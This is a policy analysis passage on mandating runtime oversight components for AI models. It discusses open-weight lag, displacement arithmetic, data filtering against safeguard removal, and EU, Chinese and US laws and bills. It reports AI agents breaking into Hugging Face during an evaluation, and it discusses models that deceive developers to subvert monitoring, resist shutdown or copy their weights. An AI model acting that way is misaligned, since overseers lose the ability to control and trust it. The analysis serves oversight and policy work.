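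A foreign host is a company abroad that runs an open model and sells access to it. It could easily operate an oversight component, since all its customers' traffic passes through its servers. A government can set conditions for hosts that sell to its residents, but a host with no staff or assets in the country can ignore them.

Price won't keep a blocked user from switching to such a host. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares the cost of one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models from China. DeepSeek's model got less far than the Claude models, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with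 Claude.

On a personal device there is no host, so any duty would fall on a private individual, and nobody would know if they ignored it. For now the largest open models are too big for home computers, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated among actors with the resources to run and retrain them. But any given level of ability may soon be available in a model that runs at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

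### How far open models trail closed ones

The usual measure is a lag, the time between a closed model's reaching some level of performance and an open model's matching it. Recent estimates differ with the subject and the tests:

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
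| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Casper and Mindermann, July 2026 | Common benchmarks, across capabilities | 3 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. The lower end of its new range comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The upper end comes from longer simulated attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Epoch AI's later figure uses a different index and a newer open model, GLM-5.3, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

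A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit known flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, achieved it in 20 of the 41 attempts on average.

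Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done so before, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence about small and poorly protected businesses rather than banks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations in these tests, and Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed.

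The lag is roughly how long a mandated safeguard on closed models can keep a new capability from people who want to misuse it. Suppose every closed developer ran a perfect component. If the lag were four months, a capability that first appeared in a closed model in January would be available without any component by about May. The component would still be useful in May because it would be guarding the closed models' newer capabilities. It would therefore delay misusers' access to each new capability, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders do with the time.

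A delay of a few months can help quite a lot in cybersecurity. AISI describes it as a preparation window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. But attackers can learn from the repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The delay probably helps less in biology, since new vaccines and better laboratory controls take longer than software patches. AISI cautions that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other subjects.

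The lag between closed and open models could also change suddenly. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI does not claim that open models will match those advances within seven months.

### The displacement arithmetic

A blocked user who moves to an open model may still do the harm. To include this in the earlier formula, let *c* be coverage, *r* recall, and *s* the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. Then:

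harm prevented = *c* × *r* × (1 − *s*)

With 80 per cent coverage and 95 per cent recall, the component prevents 76 per cent of harm if nobody succeeds elsewhere. If half the blocked attempts do, the figure falls to 38 per cent. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Every attempt would succeed without the component, and all attempts would do equal harm.
- The coverage figure is for harmful attempts, not for ordinary traffic.
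- Recall is the same on every covered path, and a flagged attempt ends there, with no second try on the same service.
- An attempt that succeeds elsewhere does as much harm as it would have done on the original service.
- Nobody avoids the covered service in advance. People who do so reduce *c*.

Assuming that all attackers do equal harm probably makes the result too optimistic, because the most determined attackers are likely to do the most damage and to be the most willing to switch models. Assuming that attackers who switch do as much harm as before makes it too pessimistic when the alternative model is less capable. If they did only half as much harm, the component would prevent 57 per cent of the harm instead of 38.

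Displacement also changes which improvements are worth making. Raising recall to 99 per cent brings the figure from 38 per cent to about 40. Raising coverage to 90 per cent instead brings it to about 43, and halving the share that succeeds elsewhere brings it to 57.

The share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere depends on the task. Open models can already write a convincing fraudulent email, so blocking one on a closed service may prevent almost no harm. If only the newest closed model can carry out an attack, that share should be close to zero until an open model catches up. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of blocked attempts succeed elsewhere during the first five months after a capability appears, and 80 per cent after that. The component then prevents about 61 per cent of the harm in each of the first five months and 15 per cent in each later month, or 34 per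 cent over the first year if attempts arrive evenly. A regulator who measured only the first month would greatly overestimate the component's effect over the year.

### Duties on hosts and computing providers

A legislature that wanted to reduce displacement could place a duty at four points outside the developer's own service:

| Who or what carries the duty | What it can cover | What it leaves out | Cost to users |
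|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial hosts | Customers who pay a company to run an open model | Foreign hosts, and people who run their own copies | Another company inspects their messages |
| Computing providers | Large rentals of processors | Small rentals, private hardware and, normally, the content of the work | Identity checks and less confidentiality |
| Chips | New chips with the control built in | Chips already sold | Less control over their own hardware |
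| The weights themselves | Every copy, wherever it runs | Information that users supply, and enough further training | Lost knowledge for legitimate specialists |

Commercial hosts are the most natural place for a runtime component. They receive every message and answer, as a closed developer does. They also hold the weights, so they can use activation classifiers, which take little compute. But each model needs its own activation classifier, so a host that offers hundreds of models, many of them customers' own modified versions, would have to build and test hundreds of classifiers or pay to run a separate one that works with every model.

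Such a duty could prevent more harm, but the gain would shrink if the people it blocked succeeded elsewhere. Take the case in which half of blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, and suppose 60 per cent of those successes happen on hosts that the duty covers. If those hosts also had 95 per cent recall, the share succeeding elsewhere would fall from 50 per cent to about 21, and the harm prevented would rise from 38 per cent to about 60. If everyone the hosts blocked then succeeded abroad or at home, the harm prevented would return to 38 per cent. In practice some would give up, particularly those who lack the equipment to run a large model.

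This would give users less privacy. Many organisations choose open models to keep their data away from model providers. They could still run a model on their own machines, but the smallest organisations can't afford to, so they would have the least choice.

A website that only distributes weights, unlike a host that runs them, never receives users' conversations with the model. It could still remove copies that someone has stripped of safeguards, and Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring publicly hosted derivatives for signs of misuse. Removal makes those copies harder to find but does not affect the ones people have already downloaded.

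A computing provider rents out processors, and the customer decides what to run on them. The provider can check who the customer is and how many processors they use. It could read the customer's prompts only by looking inside the rented machine, which may also hold medical records or another company's source code. Requiring this would force the provider to break a promise of confidentiality that much ordinary business depends on.

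Identity checks are less intrusive, but a rule limited to large customers would miss most misuse of existing models, because retraining a small model takes far less computation than training a frontier one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) spent about 17 hours on two processors running an unusually long attack on the safeguards of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They report that others have consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred training steps, compared with 10,000 in their own test. Larger models need more equipment, so a threshold might catch someone who retrained the best open models, but it would also catch universities and start-ups doing so for good reasons.

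### Chips and 3D printers

A chip can't judge a conversation as a classifier does, because it performs much the same multiplications whether a model is writing a poem or instructions for making a poison. It might instead block software that lacks an approved signature, or provide attestation of what it is running. To enforce a runtime component this way, the chip would have to block every unapproved combination of model and software. Researchers who modify open models would need permission for each change, and whoever controlled the approvals would have a great deal of power over everyone else's computers. The scheme wouldn't cover chips already in use, so its coverage would start low and rise only as owners replaced them.

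Bills proposed in U.S. states in 2026 would require 3D printers to refuse firearm files, applying a similar idea to another general-purpose machine. A program would judge whether a file contained a forbidden part. This is easier than classifying conversations because a part has a definite shape, although many gun components resemble ordinary tubes and brackets. Because a printer is a physical product, the state can also inspect it at the point of sale, but it has no such opportunity when someone downloads a file of weights.

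In both cases, the owner can avoid the check. Hobbyists already build printers from parts and replace the software that controls them, so a person determined to print a gun could use a printer without the check. The check might still stop a curious teenager with a shop-bought printer. Even that modest benefit is harder to get with open models, because one expert can publish a model with the check removed, and the teenager can run it without modifying anything.

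### Safeguards inside the weights

The remaining option is to make the model itself less capable of harm, so that every copy carries the safeguard. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the text the model first learns from, so that an attacker has to teach it that knowledge from scratch. Later training tends to teach a model to withhold knowledge it still has, which an attacker can often recover.

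O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their procedure had two stages:

1. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list. If it found fewer than two, the document stayed in the training data. About 92 per cent of documents passed at this point.
2. A small classifier read the others and removed those it judged too close to the forbidden subject.

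The second stage used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. In a stricter version, the team skipped this stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged. They then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the unfiltered data.

The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered models on general knowledge but much worse on questions about the forbidden subject, scoring at the level of chance on one of the two tests. They still substantially resisted relearning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best alternative methods could withstand. Harmless further training didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the alternatives.

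This is good evidence that filtering makes retraining more expensive, but the models were far behind the frontier. The team had trained them only until the unfiltered one correctly answered half the questions in a four-option test of the subject. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example by a search tool. Adding a second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack. A filtered model connected to the internet may therefore still need a component that inspects what it retrieves, and anyone running an open model can leave that component out.

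The loss to users is also less certain than the results on general knowledge suggest. The team's test of harmless biology used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genomics because they overlapped too much with the subject being filtered out. The study therefore provides the least evidence about what a filtered model would lose for virologists, who already suffer most from wrongful refusals. A closed developer can restore a virologist's access by changing a setting, but a virologist using filtered weights would have to retrain the model or supply the missing papers herself.

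In later work, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss was ineffective.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at tasks involving other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, although the largest had only 3 billion parameters.

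In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further than filtering the training text. During training, they also repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much further training to bring the model level with an unfiltered one as they would have needed after filtering alone. The model had 1 billion parameters, about a thousandth the size of the largest model Z.AI has published. Stronger suppression also reduces performance somewhat on the text that the developer wants to keep, though this trade-off improved as the models grew.

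*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes that closed developers offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the full one. A developer could adapt this by publishing only the filtered weights and keeping the full model on its own servers, behind a runtime component. The public could then download and modify the filtered model, and specialists who need the knowledge it lacks could use the full model under supervision.

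Data filtering doesn't meet the definition of a runtime oversight component, because it happens before the model exists and can't intervene afterwards. A law that required only a component would therefore give developers no reason to filter, but they might have one if the law limited how much dangerous help a published model could give after realistic retraining.

### The benefits of open weights

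Open weights let people outside the developer examine a model, and some safety research, including work by AISI, depends on access to a model's internal numbers. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and a university can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Users can also rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw. Open models spread control of the technology and increase competition.

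Defenders of open models can also argue that restricting them would do little to reduce harm. If an open release only matches what attackers can already get elsewhere, it adds almost no danger and still has real benefits. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend comparing each release with existing alternatives. This reasoning is the displacement argument applied to a single release, and it is convincing for models well behind the frontier.

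This argument is much weaker for the first open model to reach a dangerous level of ability, because the alternatives then are closed models with safeguards. It can also justify a series of releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if their combined effect is large. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend, and to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could modify it to do rather than by how it behaves on release.

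The strongest reply is probably that defenders need open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A company under attack has to examine malicious code, and a cyber classifier on a closed service may block that work. With an open model, the company can start at once on its own computers, without applying for trusted access. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

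Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case partly supports Delangue, but Hugging Face is a technology company with unusual expertise in running open models. A hospital with two IT staff would gain less from downloading the same model, while its attackers would gain just as much.

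A staged release could preserve many of these benefits. Z.AI, which wrote the risk framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own programming interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only through an interface, an oversight component can cover all its use, and defenders can prepare before the weights are public. A legal minimum for this interface-only period would lengthen the lag without banning open models. However, the open models that lead in these cyber tests come from Chinese companies, so an American or British minimum would have little effect on the lag unless China adopted one too.

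## What do existing and proposed laws require?

By December 2026, neither the European Union, China, nor any of the three American states with laws on frontier models had required a runtime oversight component on every access path. China comes closest, with a standard that provides for checking user inputs with keywords or classifiers, but the standard is formally voluntary and applies to services offered to the public. Companies that run companion chatbots in California could hardly comply with state law without some kind of runtime oversight component, mainly for conversations about self-harm. Developers of the most capable models must manage severe risks or publish how they do so, but they choose their own safeguards.

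| Enacted law | What it requires | Whom it binds | Access paths | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Logs, and people who can stop the system | Providers and deployers of listed uses | Any path that leads to such a use | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | A result: reduced risk, by means the developer chooses | Developers | Every path on the EU market, including open weights | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
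| EU ban on generating intimate images and child abuse material (from December 2026) | A result, apparently with reasonable safeguards | Providers and deployers | Systems on the EU market | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| China's generative AI measures, with standard GB/T 45654-2025 | A result in the measures, input checks in the standard | Providers of public services | Chat products and programming interfaces | Suspension, plus fines under other laws |
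| California SB 243 | A protocol to prevent self-harm content | Operators of companion chatbots | Those products only | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, and keeping to one's own published plan | Large frontier developers | Whatever the plan covers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Whatever the plan covers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

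Illinois has a third law of the Californian kind, SB 315.

### Logs and a stop button in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly by their use. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, for example, but the shopkeeper's invoice assistant isn't, even if both run on the same model. A developer that sells general access to a model doesn't take on high-risk duties just because a customer could build a recruitment tool with it. A customer that builds and markets such a tool takes on the duties of a provider.

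Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically over their lifetime, and the provider and deployer must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires the provider to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to recognise anomalies, override an output and halt the system with a stop button or similar control.

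These articles require the recording function of a runtime component and part of the intervention function, but they leave the judging to a person. An employer could probably comply with a log, an off switch and a trained recruiter who reviews each ranking. The recruiter must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Manheim and Homewood had much the same worry about human approval. Awareness may not help much if the recruiter has 300 rankings to review in a morning.

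The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

### The Code of Practice and its list of safeguards

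The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models matter more for chat products and programming interfaces. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not prescribe a technology for doing so.

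The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and others must do so in another adequate way. Signatories promise safety mitigations that are appropriate and sufficiently robust under attack. One of the Code's eight examples is "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs". Others include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users.

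Because these are only examples, a signatory may choose measures that don't include a runtime component, but it still has to justify its choice. That would be difficult for a hosted model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because attackers seem to get past a model's own refusals much faster than they get past dedicated classifiers. For such a model, the Code comes close to requiring a runtime component in practice. The pressure to include one is much weaker outside the severe risks the Code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

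The duty to mitigate applies to the model itself, so a developer still has it after selling through a cloud reseller or publishing the weights. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork but not from the systemic-risk duties. The Code ties the choice of mitigations to how the developer releases the model, so a filter would be a poor way to comply if the weights are published and any user can leave it out.

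The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the activity at Hugging Face, so the Act probably didn't cover it. The Act also mostly doesn't cover people who modify an open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally become responsible as providers only if their changes take more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Stripping out a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

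### Does the December ban depend on missing safeguards?

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban appears to depend partly on whether a system has safeguards. The European Parliament's negotiating position exempted systems with effective measures to stop users from creating such images. The agreement Parliament reached with the member states in May 2026 prohibits companies from marketing a system whose purpose is to create this material, or one that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. It also prohibits deployers from using a system to create it.

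A "nudifier" app would therefore be illegal because of its purpose, whatever filters it had. A general image generator could stay on the market if its safeguards were reasonable. These might not include a runtime component. The developer could instead remove sexual images from the training data, for instance, and for open weights this may be the only measure with much chance of lasting. But a hosted service can check each prompt and each finished image at modest cost, and a regulator would probably ask why if it didn't.

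This ban seems more likely than any other EU rule to result in a runtime oversight component on ordinary consumer traffic, though only for one kind of content. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, and the exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices.

### China's checks on user inputs

China regulates generative AI mainly through the services that companies offer to the public. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the model. If someone is using the service for illegal activities, the provider must warn them or restrict their access, keep records and report them to the authorities. The Measures don't specify how providers must discover illegal content or use, but a provider that didn't monitor for them would soon have trouble complying.

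GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. It provides for checking users' inputs with tools such as keyword lists and classification models. None of the American or European laws in the table refers as directly to a component that does this.

The standard's legal force is weaker than its wording suggests. The "T" marks it as recommended, so departing from it is not in itself an offence. But a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The standard grew out of a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, written to support those assessments, so a company that wants its service approved has good reason to treat the standard as binding.

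TC260-003 also shows how an official test can cover both kinds of error. A service had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The 5 per cent limit is a hundred times the share of real queries that Anthropic's final system flagged. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese test questions cover subjects such as politics and religion and are more borderline than most real queries. Both limits apply to the service as a whole, so a provider could meet them by retraining the model instead of adding a filter.

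Much of the content these rules forbid is political, and a component that blocks bomb-making instructions can also enforce censorship. The rules cover programming interfaces as well as chat products if the service is open to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company's internal use or research.

Separate rules on human-like AI services, which imitate a human personality and form emotional bonds with users, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 required providers to recognise extreme distress and growing dependence, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. No provider could do this for millions of users without software that reads the conversations as they happen. The draft therefore in effect required a runtime oversight component, although again only for one kind of product.

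### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243 took a similar approach earlier. It has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

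The statute doesn't prescribe any software, so an operator could try to comply by instructing the model to make the referrals itself. But from July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. A model can't count referrals across millions of separate conversations, so operators need a separate system to detect and record each one, which is most of a simple runtime component.

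SB 243 excludes customer service bots and many video game characters. It wouldn't apply to a conversation with a shop's help desk bot, even if it would cover the same conversation with the same model in a companion app. It's debatable whether the law covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, because its definition depends on a system's ability to meet social needs, and many people use these assistants for company.

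Anyone injured by a violation can sue without a regulator's involvement and recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator whose component fails in many conversations could face many small claims.

### Frontier developers and their own promises

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk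 from internal use of their models.

The law doesn't require any particular classifier, filter or monitor, but the framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent "oversight mechanisms". A developer therefore has to write something about how it monitors its own agents. It could probably comply by disclosing that it samples a tiny share of some internal traffic, as Anthropic does.

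Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can then check their claims. Legislators hoped to learn enough from the disclosures to write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also recommends starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

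A published framework still has legal force. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. If a company writes that it screens all customer traffic for biological misuse, it breaks the law by leaving one reseller's platform unscreened, while a competitor that promised nothing about resellers can do the same legally. This gives a company's lawyers an incentive to keep its promises vague. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

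Under SB 53, "deploying" a model doesn't include giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Even a framework that promised classifiers on every deployed model might therefore not cover access by contractors who rate answers, which is the access Anthropic overlooked.

The duty to report incidents is narrow too. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the state could probably have required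 a report only if it could show deception. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to reduce opposition.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the original RAISE Act, which required appropriate safeguards and prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That duty to achieve a result might have required a runtime oversight component in practice for some models. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois SB 315 also rests on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the most demanding bills have failed, while those that mirror what companies already do have become law.

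California may be able to regulate the testing of AI models under existing law. In November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The complaint, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), accuses the company of testing models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". No court has accepted this claim yet. If one did, developers would have a strong reason to monitor their evaluations, but they would have to work out from the judgment how much monitoring was enough.

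### OpenAI's request and California's November report

OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 before it passed. The consultant Goryachev (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* that on 22 August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen the law. It wants frontier models to be monitored during training and evaluation as well as after deployment, and cybersecurity to be stronger throughout development. These changes would cover the route by which OpenAI's own agents escaped, which product rules almost always miss.

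The request goes further than Goryachev's description suggests, because SB 53 requires a plan and reports but doesn't clearly require a company to monitor a model's use after deployment either. But a duty to monitor would not by itself require a company to intervene. OpenAI's staff had an alert well before the break-in and let the evaluation run. An amendment that only copied the word "monitoring" into the statute would not have changed that.

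California's own plans are broader. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a "kill switch" of the kind he had rejected in a bill two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. Under its plan, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards, and independent bodies would verify compliance during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reports. Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, which would cover the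 Hugging Face break-in.

The most detailed proposals concern shutdown and would require each company to have a tested plan for stopping its models. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary supporting the report, lists some of the failures the company would have to test for: the model resists, it copies its weights elsewhere, or an outsider gains control of it. The plan would involve cloud companies and cover halting training runs, disabling agents and restricting access, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

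Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could order a shutdown itself if a company didn't act. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. The state would have to lift the order once the danger passed.

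This would require one function of a runtime component, the ability to halt a model, and it would reach further than any enacted law because it covers training and internal use. But halting a model helps only if somebody notices the danger in time, and OpenAI and Anthropic both learned of their models' break-ins only afterwards. Neither a kill switch nor a 48-hour deadline would have helped until they knew. A requirement to monitor models closely would matter more, but the state has yet to write the new baseline standards that could include one.

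According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable. A shutdown order, like a component mandate, would have little effect on downloaded copies.

None of these recommendations is binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised, in comments to CalMatters, to put incident reporting and "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Wiblin expects that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect only in January 2028. A bill passed by a two-thirds majority could take effect on signature. In a special session, a bill would need only a simple majority, but it would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin also expects companies to challenge such a law on grounds of free speech, due process and California's power to regulate outside its borders.

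### Bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The bill is essentially SB 53 with outside reviewers, and it does not mention a runtime component.

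The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An earlier draft would have fined companies up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June. At that rate, a large company that left a path uncovered for a month could owe $30 million, but only if it had promised to cover that path. A single violation of SB 53 could cost it $1 million.

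Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revised version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

On the same day, Trahan's colleagues Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text. Their announcement doesn't mention filtering or runtime monitoring, though a safety framework could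 include both.

Other proposals each cover one function of a runtime component. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend them or cut off users. The Stop Rogue AI Act, announced by its sponsors in September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on tracking AI agents, monitoring their actions and deciding whether those actions fall within accepted uses. This comes closest to describing a runtime component for agents, but WLRN describes the result as guidelines, which an organisation could presumably ignore.

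A group of senators has instead discussed requiring developers to prevent harm by whatever means they choose. Under the proposal described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to do so. Whether "reasonable steps" included a classifier would depend on what the best companies already did. Anthropic and OpenAI both run classifiers for biology, so a rival without one might find it hard to show that its own steps were reasonable.

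Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would require testing, disclosure and independent evaluation, and would let a federal judge suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could do so only if there were an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills leave everyday safeguards to the developer.

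Congress could also decide whether states may go further. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A state law requiring a classifier on every access path doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories, so companies and states would probably have fought over it in court. Trahan's revision would allow state laws that are more protective than the federal law. California could then require a component even if Congress did not, and a developer that wanted a single nationwide system might install it everywhere.

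## Who should carry the duty, and how should it be written?

No legislature has yet required an oversight component on every access path to a model, so drafters have no AI statute to copy. The closest precedent comes from the stock market. In 2010, US regulators were dealing with some customers who reached the exchanges by a route that bypassed their brokers' checks.

### The Market Access Rule

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast-trading customers use the broker's identifier to send orders to an exchange without going through the broker's systems. In the riskiest version, called "naked" access, no filter checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for trades it might not know about, and some brokers relied on assurances that the customers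 had their own controls.

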